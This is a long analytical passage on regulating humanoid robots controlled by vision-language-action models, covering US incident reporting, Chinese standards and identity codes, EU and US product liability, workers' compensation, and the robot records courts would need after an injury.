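The 30-second rule is worth copying, because otherwise a company could say that the VLA wasn't in control if a remote operator took over just before the robot hit someone. But the rule would miss slower accidents. A robot that leaves medicine within a toddler's reach may be charging in another room by the time the child finds it. A maker may also never learn that its robot burned someone, whereas a car's airbags go off in a serious crash. Companies would also need to report what was controlling the robot.

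The CPSC could probably issue such an order without a new law, since its statute lets it demand written reports from companies by general order. It would also need to keep the order in force. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* reported in 2025 that the car order was due to expire in April 2026 and that NHTSA planned to make it permanent. In 2026 NHTSA instead asked for its approval to collect the reports to be reinstated for three years. The outcome of that request is unconfirmed.

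### Lawsuits and standards, or approval before sale

The best argument against prior approval is that no agency would know what to test. Showing that a VLA meets performance level d would take about three million hours of testing. An agency would either approve almost nothing or approve robots on weak evidence, which would give buyers false confidence. RAND, the American research organisation, concludes that existing best practices for machines with networked software could mitigate the risks in most contexts "if properly applied". That condition matters because Gruendel alleges that Figure didn't apply them.

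Companies are already sending humanoids into homes, though Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, told KQED that humanoids able to do practical tasks are at least ten years away. His estimate is a poor reason to delay rules, because a clumsy robot that can lift 70 kg could injure someone.

Voluntary standards can also be slow to change. The 2012 edition of R15.06 was replaced only after 13 years. Lawsuits come only after an injury and depend on evidence that the maker holds. Ian Stewart, a product liability lawyer writing for CLM, an insurance-claims organisation, expects the injured person's lawyers to need the robot's decision logs, its sensor data and the exact version of the model. No federal rule specifically requires a robot maker to keep this evidence.

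Updates strengthen the case for checking robots' safety before release. If 10,000 home robots each did 20 tasks a day, an update that made them burn someone once in every 100,000 tasks would injure two people a day. If the maker took three weeks to notice the pattern, 42 people would have been hurt, and a lawsuit could only compensate them.

Ingold would borrow the predetermined change control plan, which the FDA uses for medical software. The maker describes in advance which changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the maker can release any update within it without asking again. A robot maker could get approval for monthly updates that improve grasping, provided each one passed the same trials with hot drinks and simulated children. An update that taught the robot to use a stove would fall outside the plan and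 need a new review.

This addresses the problem of updates well, but the trials would still be too small to establish a very low failure rate. Approval makes most sense now for what a laboratory can measure well: how hard the arm can hit, how reliably the robot stops, and whether it can get down safely when its power fails. A requirement limited to those would not cover the boiling tea, but it would have caught a humanoid sold without a working emergency stop. Ingold thinks new federal rules are unlikely in the near term because the administration prefers deregulation.

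## Chinese standards and rules

Chinese companies make most of the world's humanoid robots, and most of the known public accidents with humanoids happened in China. The government has been quickly writing standards for these robots since late 2025, but almost none are binding yet.

### Which standards are binding

Under China's Standardization Law, mandatory national standards have the prefix GB. Companies may not make, import or sell products that violate them, and market regulators can penalise companies that do. National standards with the prefix GB/T are voluntary, as are the standards that ministries issue for particular industries. A voluntary standard can still bind a company that declares publicly, or promises a buyer in a contract, that its product complies.

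| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who can enforce it | What it asks of a learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six national humanoid standards | Voluntary, from 1 April 2027 | Buyers, through contracts; regulators, if a company claims to comply | Minimum success rates, accuracy and control speeds |
| Life-cycle management standard | Published in June 2026 | No penalty confirmed | Nothing about its behaviour; gives each robot a permanent identity |
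| Science ministry's ethics guidelines | Guidance, issued on 30 November 2026 | No penalty confirmed | Points where a person must confirm a decision, and a way to suspend or end operation |
| Nine mandatory national standards | Proposed | Market regulators, once the standards are in force | Data recording and limits on how the robot interacts with people |
| China Robot certification | Voluntary | Certification bodies, by withdrawing a certificate | Little; the tests have mainly covered hardware |
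| Shanghai governance guidelines | Non-binding, since July 2024 | Nobody | Risk warnings and emergency responses |

### The ministry's committee

In December 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology set up a committee on standards for humanoid robots and "embodied intelligence", meaning AI that acts through a physical body. SESEC's *China's First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence* lists the committee as MIIT/TC08. Under its founding plan, the committee proposes, drafts and promotes industry standards, but does not inspect robots or take them off the market.

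On 28 February 2026 the committee published its standard system, which more than 120 research institutions, companies and users helped develop, according to Henan Provincial Government's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026). The system is a plan for future standards, so a maker can't comply with or violate it. 环球网's *我国首个国家级人形机器人与具身智能标准体系发布* (2026) lists its six parts: common foundations, computing, limbs and components, complete machines, applications, and safety and ethics. The computing part is the most relevant to vision-language-action (VLA) models because it covers how companies train and deploy models. The safety and ethics part applies to a robot from development to scrapping.

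In August the ministry proposed writing at least 100 key standards by 2028, on subjects including capability tests, robot identifiers and safety governance, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). Securities Times's *人形机器人试验方法系列国家标准编制工作启动* reports that work has also started on a series of national test methods. In June the ministry consulted on industry standards for humanoids in appliance factories and in electrical substations, where wheeled robots can't reach about 30% of the inspection points, according to Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准推动人形机器人走进更多场景* (2026).

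The committee's founding plan gave priority to standards on perception, decision-making, manipulation, component interfaces and simulation, and left safety and ethics to preliminary research. As a result, the first standards published were mostly about what a robot can do. There is a reasonable case for this order, since engineers need common terms and test methods before they can set limits.

Robot makers also have a lot of influence. *加速技术迭代，筑牢安全底线* (陈子帅, 2026) names Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, and AGIBOT's co-founder, Peng Zhihui, as vice-chairs of the committee. Both know the machines well, but their companies sell them, and a Unitree humanoid kicked the girl in Xiangyang. Peng argues that close to 80% of the factory steps that people do well and conventional automation does badly depend on touch, and that the lack of standards for touch sensors is holding robots back. His priority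 would probably help safety too, because a robot with good touch sensors could notice a finger caught in its gripper.

### What the first six standards measure

China's State Administration for Market Regulation announced the first six national standards for humanoid robots in October 2026. According to CCTV's *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026), five set technical requirements and one covers simulated testing. RFID世界网's *首批六项人形机器人国标发布* (2026) calls them recommended standards. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists the part on perception with the prefix GB/T, which marks recommended standards.

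E Lei is in charge of standards at the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, which led the drafting of the part on movement. In Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), he explains some of the figures:

- A robot should approach people at no more than 0.5 metres per second.
- It must update its information about its own joints and posture at least 200 times a second, and recalculate its whole-body movement at least every 20 milliseconds.
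- With one arm, it must succeed in at least 90% of attempts to grasp rigid objects and 85% of attempts to grasp soft or fragile ones.
- It must extract and combine information with at least 95% accuracy.
- It should be able to move loads of 15 kg or more.

The speed limit is the most useful of these for preventing injuries. Beijing Daily calls it a safety red line, although it is a suggested value in a voluntary standard. The ISO/TS 15066 formula gives a force of about 330 newtons (N) for a rigid 30 kg robot walking into an adult's chest at 0.5 m/s. This is above the 280 N force limit but far below the 920 N at NEO's normal walking speed. However, as the newspaper describes it, the speed limit applies to walking, so it would not cover a kick from a robot that is standing still.

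The other figures are poor measures of danger. E says a robot with fewer than 200 updates a second can barely move, so the update-rate requirement probably excludes almost no working products. An accuracy of 95% may be fine for choosing the right box, but a robot that recognised people this reliably and met ten of them an hour would make a mistake every two hours on average. The 15 kg target encourages makers to build stronger arms, since just holding that load takes about 147 N, more than the force limit for clamping a person's hand.

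The standard for simulated testing sets fixed scenes and rules, so makers could use it to retest a VLA after each update. This would work best if the scenes included people who get in the robot's way.

### ISO standards and the China Robot mark

China has also adopted several of the ISO standards covered earlier. GB/T 36008 corresponds to ISO/TS 15066, including its contact limits, and GB/T 36530 corresponds to the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 for personal care robots. Both are voluntary. Older editions of ISO 10218 were adopted in 2011 and 2013 as GB 11291, with the prefix for mandatory standards, but they cover industrial settings and so are of little use for robots in a museum. It is unconfirmed whether China has adopted the 2025 editions. All of these standards have the same gaps on learned controllers as the ISO originals. The new national standard on decisions and planning is not based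 on any international standard because its drafters found no foreign equivalent.

China Robot certification, which dates from 2016, is also voluntary. A certification body tests a robot against published standards, mainly for electrical safety, mechanical safety and electromagnetic interference. Hospitals or local governments can require the certificate when they buy robots, which gives makers a good reason to get one.

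### An identity code for every robot

In June 2026 the committee launched a platform that gives each humanoid a permanent 29-character code. Xinhua's *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理* (2026) reports that the platform had coded more than 28,000 robots from over 100 companies, and that all of Unitree's robots were connected to it. The committee's chair, Xie Shaofeng, said one reason for the platform was that, without reliable data from the robot, it is hard to tell after an accident whether the user made a mistake or the product was defective.

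The accompanying standard requires makers to file a record of every humanoid robot sold or used in China. Xinhua presents this as compulsory, but a ministry's industry standards are normally voluntary, so it is unclear what would happen to a maker that refused.

A repairer who replaces a key part has to get permission, link the part to the robot's code and test the robot again. This rule is sensible for a knee motor, but in a robot run by a vision-language-action model, a new version of the model can change the robot's behaviour much more than a new motor does. Unless the committee treats the model as a key part, a maker could replace it without testing the robot again.

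The code also identifies only the machine. 陈, 原 and 李 (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, write that one robot may depend on a manufacturer, a model company, a cloud provider and an integrator, and possibly none of them understands the whole system. The model company may not know what movements its output causes, and the manufacturer may not be able to explain a model update. The lawyers warn that investigators can't reconstruct an accident if the records of software versions, permissions and events don't match. The platform would be much more useful if it linked each robot's code to its current model version. If it also collected hours of use and injuries, China could calculate an injury rate for humanoids, which nobody has now.

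### Proposals for mandatory standards

On 2 December 2026 the industry ministry proposed nine mandatory national standards for humanoid robots. *Humanoid robot ethics standard* (Stan, 2026) lists their subjects as electrical safety, mechanical safety, chargers, electromagnetic compatibility, cryptography, sensitive personal data, data recording, management of the whole machine, and ethics.

The ministry's notice, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), asks for comments by 9 December on whether to start the nine projects. The ethics proposal is therefore at an earlier stage than the draft rules described in some press reports, including The Straits Times' *China plans rules to stop people falling for robots* (2026). The ministry still has to consult on full texts and get them approved, so the standards probably won't bind anyone before late 2027.

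Most coverage has been about emotions, because the ethics standard would require a one-touch switch for a robot's emotional mode and forbid robots from encouraging emotional dependence. The standards on mechanical safety and data recording will probably matter more for injuries. The first could set limits on force and pinching, and records kept under the second could show whether a VLA, a replayed routine or a remote operator was in control when someone was hurt. It isn't clear from the titles alone whether the standards will do either.

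The ethics standard also has some bearing on physical harm. Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026) reports that it would cover algorithms and accountability, and would require a robot to get the user's confirmation before intimate physical contact. That could protect someone's dignity when a care robot helps them wash, but it wouldn't prevent the robot from dropping a person who had agreed to be lifted. Stan reports that UBTech, Unitree and AGIBOT are helping to draft this standard.

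Two days earlier, the science ministry had issued ethics guidelines for companies that develop intelligent robots. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that developers should enable people to take control of a robot and to suspend, adjust or end its operation. For highly autonomous robots, developers should also define which decisions the robot may take alone and which ones a person must confirm, according to 第一财经's *人形机器人需要全生命周期的严规管控* (2026), an editorial in a business newspaper.

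A VLA chooses new movements several times a second, so nobody can confirm each one. The rule could still work for whole tasks. A home robot could ask for confirmation before it picks up a kettle or a knife, as long as it can reliably recognise them. If it asked before every task, though, its owner would soon start agreeing without looking.

### Local rules

The Shanghai guidelines were issued by five local organisations, including Shanghai's law society and an AI industry association. They say makers should build in risk warnings and emergency responses and train users. Hangzhou, where Unitree is based, has had a binding regulation on embodied-intelligence robots since May 2025, but its main purpose is to promote the industry. Beijing, Wuhan, Chengdu and Ningbo are among the cities that have agreed to promote the identity platform. None of these measures sets how close a robot in a Chengdu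 mall may come to customers.

Since 2007, a national rule has required organisers to have a police permit and a safety plan for public events where they expect at least 1,000 people. The rule excludes activities that parks, theatres and entertainment venues run as part of their daily business, so it probably didn't apply when a robot kicked a boy at an amusement park in Urumqi.

### After the public injuries

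After the accident in Chengdu, the organisers stopped the show and removed the robot. Asia Business Daily reports that Chinese internet users accused companies of holding public demonstrations too early and criticised poor safety management in crowded places. Some people in the industry called the accidents growing pains, while others wanted much stricter standards for public demonstrations.

The national measures do not yet include those stricter standards. It is unconfirmed whether any Chinese authority has issued guidance on barriers, rules for companies that rent out robots, or a requirement to insure the robots. The Xiangyang case ended in a settlement, so it produced no court ruling for organisers to follow. The 第一财经 editorial calls for legislation on how companies design, use and scrap humanoids, but it focuses on ethics and personal data. No national law on humanoids is confirmed.

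The mandatory standards may not fill this gap, because most of them appear to cover the product itself. A robot could meet every limit on wiring and sharp edges and still kick a child the organiser let stand next to it. The ethics standard would set duties for operators, so the ministry could include a minimum distance from bystanders there or in the standard on managing the whole machine.

Such a distance is easy to work out. Suppose a robot 1.3 metres tall walks out of its marked performing area at 1 m/s, and a staff member takes two seconds to stop it. It travels two metres and could then fall another 1.3 metres, so a sturdy rail 3.3 metres from the marked area would keep it away from the audience. The organiser would need a tape measure and someone with a stop button, and the same method would work whether the robot was running a VLA or a recorded dance.

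### Can standards run ahead of the harm?

E Lei argues for writing standards early so that humanoid makers can get guidance before they commit to a design, whereas older industries, he says, mass-produced goods first and added standards later. He describes the figures as minimum requirements that leave companies free to choose their own technology. China already had more than 140 humanoid makers by the end of 2025 (Robotics and Automation News, 2026), and persuading that many companies to change finished products would be difficult.

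China is combining the standards with workplace trials. In June the industry ministry and the regulator of state-owned companies started a scheme to get humanoids working regularly at selected sites by the end of 2026, and to build the capacity to deploy them on a scale of 10,000. This could reveal faults while the robots are still among trained workers. A maker that found a dangerous fault at one site could use the identity codes to trace every other robot of the same model. The United States has no comparable system.

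The trials also put pressure on companies to deploy robots quickly. Each participant is asked to state on the scheme's reporting form how many robots it will have in place by November 2026. The form's worked example is a robot that plugs test connectors carrying several hundred volts into battery packs. This job exposes workers to electric arcs, so taking people out of it is a safety benefit. The example requires a success rate of at least 99% and no more than 15 seconds per operation, but sets no target for contact force or distance from people. At 15 seconds per operation, a 1% failure rate means about 2.4 failures an hour. If a technician has to go in and fix each failure, the scheme could recreate the situation in which industrial robots have most often killed people, where someone is clearing a fault beside a machine that still has power.

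Critics can also point out that voluntary standards didn't keep spectators at a distance. That criticism is partly unfair to the six national standards, which don't apply until April 2027, months after the August 2026 kick. Even if they had been in force, though, the published figures would have limited how fast the robot walked towards the girl in Xiangyang, but not how close she could stand while it kicked.

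Early standards could therefore prevent many injuries in factories and substations, where few humanoids work so far. The standards came too late for shows, although performances were already one of the main uses of humanoids when the committee chose its priorities. The ministry could still write a short mandatory rule on barriers, trained staff and stop buttons for performances without first solving any of the problems of testing a learned controller.

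## Who pays when a robot injures someone

A family has a home robot run by a vision-language-action (VLA) model. A friend visits with her four-year-old son, and the host tells the robot to clear the table. The robot picks up an open pot of just-boiled water, tips it on the way to the sink and scalds the boy. The night before, the robot's maker had installed a new version of the model. The maker builds its models by adapting another company's foundation model, a large general-purpose network that many firms build on.

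This case is invented, and no court appears to have ruled on a real one like it. The boy's family could seek compensation from the robot's maker, the model company, the shop that sold it or the host. They would have to prove different things in the European Union, the United States and China.

After a robot kicked a child in Urumqi, Nisevic and Ge (2026) argued in *When a Robot Kicks a Child* that liability may be the wrong place to start, and that it is more pressing to ask why the robot could hurt a child at all. They are right that compensation comes too late for the child. But liability rules also affect how safe later robots are, because a maker that expects to pay for every scald has a reason to design a gripper that picks up only pots with lids.

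### Europe's new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires a manufacturer to compensate people injured by its defective product, even if it was careful. The family must prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the boy's injury. National law can't cap the compensation. A contract can't exclude the manufacturer's liability, so nothing the host agreed to during set-up affects the boy's claim.

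The Directive covers products first supplied in the EU after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues only for products supplied before that date. On a literal reading, neither covers a robot supplied on 9 December itself. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's draft law avoids this gap by starting a day earlier, but that on 4 December the government still hadn't sent a bill to parliament. An Austrian family might therefore have to use the old rules for a while, because a directive normally needs a national law before someone can rely on it against a private company. Germany passed its law on 8 October.

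Robots already in homes also stay under the old rules, at least at first. If an update is a "substantial modification", the robot counts as a new product from that moment. A maker's planned monthly updates will rarely meet the Machinery Regulation's definition of that term. The family could argue instead that the new AI model is a separate product, since the Directive counts software as a product whether it runs on the robot or in the cloud. It is unclear whether a court would accept this for an update to an old robot.

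### When the robot counts as defective

Under European Union law, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider several circumstances relevant to these robots, including reasonably foreseeable use, which covers the predictable behaviour of children, and any ability to keep learning or gain new features after the sale. Under the law's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product to be able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. A warning in the manual about hot drinks can't make an otherwise defective robot safe.

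The maker could reply that people spill boiling water too. Suppose its robots scald someone once in a million table clearings, and people do so ten times as often. Buyers might sensibly prefer the robot, but its lower scalding rate may not help the maker in court. The preamble treats a glass bottle that explodes in ordinary use as an obvious malfunction, however rarely bottles explode. A robot that pours boiling water on a child in plain view looks similar. The maker could fairly answer that hardly anyone knows what to expect from a household robot, whereas most people know a bottle shouldn't explode.

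Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. The Directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software or updates within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer that can send updates to the robot still has control of it, so it can't use this defence if an overnight update causes the defect. If the manufacturer fixes the model the next morning, the fix alone doesn't prove that the earlier version was defective.

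The host may have been careless to leave boiling water on the table, but under the Directive, a third party's mistake doesn't reduce the maker's liability to the injured boy either. The maker may be able to recover part of the money from the host under national law.

The family has three years to sue after it learns of the injury, the defect and who is responsible, but the right to compensation normally ends ten years after the robot was first supplied. Ordinary updates don't restart the ten years. If the robot were eleven years old, the boy might have no claim against the maker under the Directive, even though the maker had replaced the robot's AI model the night before.

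### Proving a defect inside a network

A family can't inspect a model's billions of parameters, and an expert who did would learn little. The European Union therefore lets courts order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claim is plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the company to present technical evidence in an understandable form. Courts must then presume some of what the family would otherwise have to prove.

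| What has happened or what the family shows | What the court presumes | How this could apply to the scald |
|---|---|---|
| The maker fails to disclose evidence it has to disclose | A defect | The maker withholds the robot's camera images |
| The robot breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm | A defect | The robot lacks a recording function that the law requires |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the injury | A defect | The robot turns the pot upside down over the boy |
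| The robot is defective, and the injury is typical of that defect | Causation | The grip loosens under heavy loads, and a heavy pot slips |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The point that is too hard to prove | Nobody can explain why the network tilted the pot |

The last route was written with cases like this in mind, since the preamble gives machine learning as an example of technical complexity. The family doesn't have to explain how the network works or why that makes the proof difficult, but it still has to show that a defect is likely. The maker can rebut any of the presumptions, for example by showing that the host had bumped the robot's arm.

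A maker could also avoid liability through the development-risk defence, by proving that the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under its control couldn't have revealed the defect. Showing that the maker itself didn't know is not enough. Whether the defence succeeds depends largely on how broadly a court describes the defect. Nobody could have known that this version would tip this pot in this kitchen, but researchers had already published tests in which general-purpose models moved dangerous objects over people's hands. If courts accepted the narrow description, almost any maker of a learned controller could use the defence, so the broad one seems better. Countries can also remove the defence for particular types of product when the public interest justifies it, so a government could do this for home robots.

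### The law that Europe dropped

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have helped injured people get evidence about high-risk AI, and in some cases courts would have presumed that a careless act caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. The withdrawal makes little difference to the boy's claim against the maker, because he doesn't have to prove fault. It would matter more if a cleaning company had sent the robot and carelessly skipped a safety check, since the family's claim against that company would depend on fault.

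On 22 October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued about reviving the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes. This argument is stronger for chatbots than for robots, because the new product rules already treat a robot much like a charger. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, said the AI Act was enough. But that Act regulates companies and doesn't give an injured person a right to compensation.

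### The company behind the foundation model

In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist member of the European Parliament, discuss one gap, which is how to assign responsibility among the companies that contribute to an AI system. Nisevic and Ge make the related point that when one company's component fails in a robot, the failure can spread through parts that other companies built.

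The new Directive largely spares the injured person's family from having to work out which company's training caused the spill. It treats a foundation model inside a robot as a component. If a defect in the model made the robot defective, the family can claim the full amount from either company, and the companies then settle their shares between themselves. The robot's maker is liable for defects in the model as well as in its own work.

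The model company is harder to sue. The family would have to show that the foundation model itself was defective, and knowing little about carrying teapots doesn't obviously make a general-purpose model defective. The company also avoids liability if it proves that the fault lay in the robot's design or in the maker's instructions. It could argue that the maker's extra training on thousands of demonstrations without hot liquids had made the original model less cautious. An expert would have to test this by comparing the model before and after that training, so both companies would need to have kept copies.

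The model company's liability could also depend on how it marketed, licensed and released the model. If it advertised the model for household robots, the public can expect more of the model than if the licence forbade controlling machines near people. If the developer gave the model away outside any commercial activity, as some university groups do with open models, only the robot's maker would be liable. A company that offers a free model to attract paying customers probably can't rely on that exception.

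In the United States, courts traditionally hold the supplier of a component liable if the component itself is defective, or if the supplier played a substantial part in integrating it into the final product and that integration made the product defective. A company that only sold access to its model would therefore be harder to hold liable than one whose engineers helped train the robot. Courts have disagreed about whether software on its own counts as a product.

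### Three American claims

American product liability is mostly state law, so the boy's chances depend partly on where he was hurt. Ian Stewart, writing for CLM, thinks none of the three traditional claims (manufacturing defect, design defect and failure to warn) fits home robots cleanly.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design. If a worker had fitted the wrist motor badly and it slipped, the family would have a simple case. A corrupted download of the new model might also count as a manufacturing defect. But if the model worked as trained, the robot had the same parameters as every other robot running that version. It didn't depart from the design, so the family would have to claim that the design itself was defective.

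Stewart asks what counts as the "design" when a neural network modifies itself after the sale. This is less of a problem for most VLAs, because their parameters stay fixed between updates. The design is the version the maker last installed before the injury, which the maker can identify exactly.

States use two main tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. This test suits the family, since jurors know what boiling water does to a child, but the maker will argue that a neural network is too technical for jurors to judge from everyday experience. Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs the danger of the design against its benefits. In many states, the family must also show a reasonable alternative design, meaning a practical change that would have reduced or avoided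 the harm. California is easier on plaintiffs, because once they show that the design caused the injury, the maker has to justify the design.

### Why another network is hard to offer as proof

For a ladder, the alternative design might be a wider foot, and an engineer can build one and show that it doesn't slip. For a vision-language-action model (VLA), the family's expert might propose more demonstrations with hot drinks, but nobody can tell what difference those would have made without training another model. That could cost millions of dollars, and the new model might spill less but hit people more often.

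Even a better model might not have prevented this spill. Suppose the maker's model tips a pot at a rate r, and the alternative does so at a lower rate r_alt. The chance that the alternative would have avoided this particular spill is roughly

1 − r_alt / r.

A civil court normally asks whether the alternative model would more likely than not have prevented the spill, so that model has to cut the spill rate by more than half. A model that cut spills from 10 in 100,000 tasks to 6 would be much safer but would probably still not satisfy the court. A reduction from 10 to 4 would be enough in principle. But if an expert ran 100,000 tasks with each model and counted 10 spills and 4, the difference could be due to chance, because a gap at least that large would appear almost one time in five even if the models were equally safe.

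The update may give the family a better option. Until the night before, the robot ran an older version that the maker had already built, tested and sold. If that version reliably kept the pot level, the maker would struggle to argue that a safer design was impractical. The maker could still argue that the new version prevents other injuries and is safer overall.

The family can also leave the network alone. A robot that carries boiling water without a temperature sensor or a lidded holder has an ordinary design problem, like a saw without a guard. The classic way to weigh such a measure is to compare its cost per robot, B, with the injury costs it would prevent. The measure is worth having if

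B < P × L,

where P is the reduction in the chance of an injury and L is the average loss. Suppose a sensor costs $40, one robot in 2,000 would scald someone during its working life, and the sensor would prevent 60% of those scalds. P is then 0.0003. With an average loss of $300,000, P × L is $90, more than twice the cost of the sensor. Courts rarely treat this as a strict formula, but jurors can follow it much more easily than an argument about training data.

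A competitor's product can show that a safety measure is practical. *Humanoid robots and the law*, an overview from the British law firm Hill Dickinson, reports that 1X restricts its robots' ability to handle heavy, sharp or hot objects. A maker without such a restriction would have to explain why, probably by arguing that its customers want robots that can do tasks such as making tea.

The missing measure has to be one that would have prevented the accident, though. A speed cap is a good alternative design if a robot's arm breaks someone's nose, but it wouldn't stop a pot from tipping slowly. In this case, the family's best example of an alternative design is probably the lidded holder.

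Stewart thinks failure to warn may be the easiest claim to bring. A maker should tell owners if the robot can't reliably distinguish a child from an adult, or if it may misunderstand a command. For the boy, this claim is weaker than it looks. If the manual said "never let the robot carry hot liquids", the maker gave a clear warning, and if it didn't, the maker can argue that the host would have ignored a warning anyway. Many courts expect a maker to design out a danger when it reasonably can, so a good warning doesn't necessarily defeat the claim about the missing holder.

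### Workers usually can't sue their employer

If a robot scalds a hotel waiter in the United States, workers' compensation pays the waiter's medical bills and part of the lost wages, whoever was at fault. In exchange, the waiter normally can't sue the hotel. This system gets money to injured workers without a long trial, but it doesn't pay for pain and suffering. A severely injured worker therefore has a strong reason to sue the robot's maker, which doesn't share the employer's protection from lawsuits. Germany's statutory accident insurance works similarly.

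The family of the worker killed at the car plant in 1979 sued the robot's manufacturer, and a jury awarded them $10 million, according to The Robot Report. Wanda Holbrook was repairing an industrial robot when it crushed her head. Her husband sued five companies that had helped design, build or install the machinery, and all five blamed her. Makers of robots with learned controllers will probably also blame people who are injured reaching in to clear a jam.

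The best-known recent case is robotics technician Peter Hinterdobler's lawsuit against Tesla and the Japanese robot maker FANUC, first reported in *Tesla factory technician sues for $51 million* (Rohrlich, 2025). By his account, as reported by Manufacturing Dive, he was helping an engineer take apart a FANUC robot at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, on 22 July 2023. When the engineer tried to remove a motor at the base, the arm suddenly released with the force of a counterbalance weight of about 8,000 pounds. It threw Hinterdobler to the floor and knocked him unconscious. His medical bills had reached about $1 million.

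He sued in a California court on 22 July 2025, two years to the day after the accident, and the case moved to federal court that September. Tesla asked the court to dismiss the claim against it, arguing that workers' compensation was his only remedy. Any ruling on that request and the case's current status are unconfirmed.

Nothing in the complaint suggests AI was involved. A heavy arm apparently released stored energy during disassembly, much like the maintenance accidents that make up most of the older record. But the case shows how the barrier affects the other parties. Hinterdobler says the robot was in a part of Tesla's factory "not designated for such equipment", so FANUC can blame Tesla even if he can't sue it.

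An injured worker may not collect all the damages a jury awards if the employer is immune from the lawsuit. In California, a defendant pays for pain and suffering only in proportion to its own share of the fault, and the jury can assign a share to the immune employer. Suppose a jury awarded $1 million for medical costs and $10 million for pain and suffering, and assigned 60% of the fault to Tesla, the employer, and 40% to FANUC, the robot's manufacturer. FANUC would owe up to the full $1 million for medical costs and $4 million for pain and suffering, and nobody would pay the remaining $6 million.

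Hinterdobler also says that Tesla introduced new rigging and safety procedures after the accident, and that Tesla has a video he hasn't been allowed to see. The video could matter more than the new procedures, because federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use later safety improvements to prove negligence or a defect. If they did, companies might put off making those improvements.

The bar on suing can also protect companies that don't directly employ the injured worker. In *Young v. ByteDance Inc* (2022), the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed a complaint against companies that hadn't directly employed the plaintiffs, because the plaintiffs hadn't adequately shown that an exception for retained control applied. A warehouse could raise the same defence against a contractor's employee injured by its robot.

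Robot makers have even more protection from lawsuits when their machines injure their own employees. In California, employees injured by a defective product their employer made can sue the employer only if it had sold or leased the product to someone else, who then supplied it for the employees' use. Tesla is testing its Optimus humanoid in its own factories. An employee injured by one there would usually get workers' compensation and could sue only outside companies, such as a parts supplier.

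### China and the Xiangyang settlement

Under China's Civil Code, the boy's family could claim compensation from either the robot's producer or its seller, without proving that either was careless. Whichever pays can recover the money from the other if the other caused the defect. This helps a family that knows which shop sold the robot but not which of several companies built it.

The family still has to prove a defect, which the Product Quality Law has long defined as an unreasonable danger to people or property, or a failure to meet a national or industry safety standard. The law has also let producers avoid liability by proving that the defect didn't exist when they put the product into circulation. That rule suits a kettle, which doesn't change after the sale, but a robot can receive a new model in an update. A court would then have to decide whether the robot entered circulation when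 the shop sold it or when the maker sent the update. The date of the update makes more sense, because the maker chose what to install and when.

The Civil Code also requires producers to act on defects they discover after the sale, for example by warning customers or recalling the product. If the maker knew that ten other robots had spilled hot water that morning, it should have restored the old version or told owners to stop using the robot. A maker that knowingly does nothing can owe punitive damages when someone dies or suffers serious harm.

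The host would be liable only for their own fault. An operator of a public venue has a more specific duty to keep visitors safe. This gives a family a simpler claim after an accident at a show, since they can cite the missing barrier without having to prove anything about the software. That may be why the family in Xiangyang dealt with the museum's operator after the robot knocked out the girl's teeth.

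According to the OECD, that dispute ended in a settlement, but its terms aren't public. A settlement usually doesn't establish who was at fault, so other families can learn little from it about what a court would award. It's also unclear whether Unitree or a rental company contributed to the payment.

### The robot's records

In all three systems, the family first has to find out who or what was moving the arm. ScienceAlert's *Viral footage of robot headbutting woman raises safety questions*, an article by robotics researchers, points out that people at a control centre can operate Tesla's Optimus remotely, while users steer Unitree's H1 with a joystick. Unitree also sells the H1 with software that lets owners develop some of their own AI functions. The same injury could therefore be the fault of the maker, an operator or a customer who programmed the robot.

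For the scalded boy, these records would be the most useful.

| Record | What it could settle |
|---|---|
| The controller in use at each moment | Whether the VLA, a fixed routine or a remote operator moved the arm |
| The model version, with a stored copy of its parameters | Whether the update changed the robot's behaviour |
| Camera images, joint measurements and the spoken instruction | Whether the boy and the steam were visible |
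| The movement the model requested and the one the motors made | Whether the model or a lower-level controller tipped the pot |
| Stops and settings of the safety controller | Whether a protective limit failed or somebody had loosened it |
| Test results from before the update | Whether the maker had tried hot liquids near children |

To test whether the update caused the injury, an expert needs the recorded images and the parameters of both versions of the model, not just their version numbers. The expert could then run each version on the same images 1,000 times. If the old version tilted the pot twice and the new one 300 times, the update would be the likely cause. This works well for the first short chunk of movement. After that, the old version would have moved the arm differently, and the cameras would have recorded different images. The expert would need a simulator to reproduce them,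 and the maker could dispute its accuracy.

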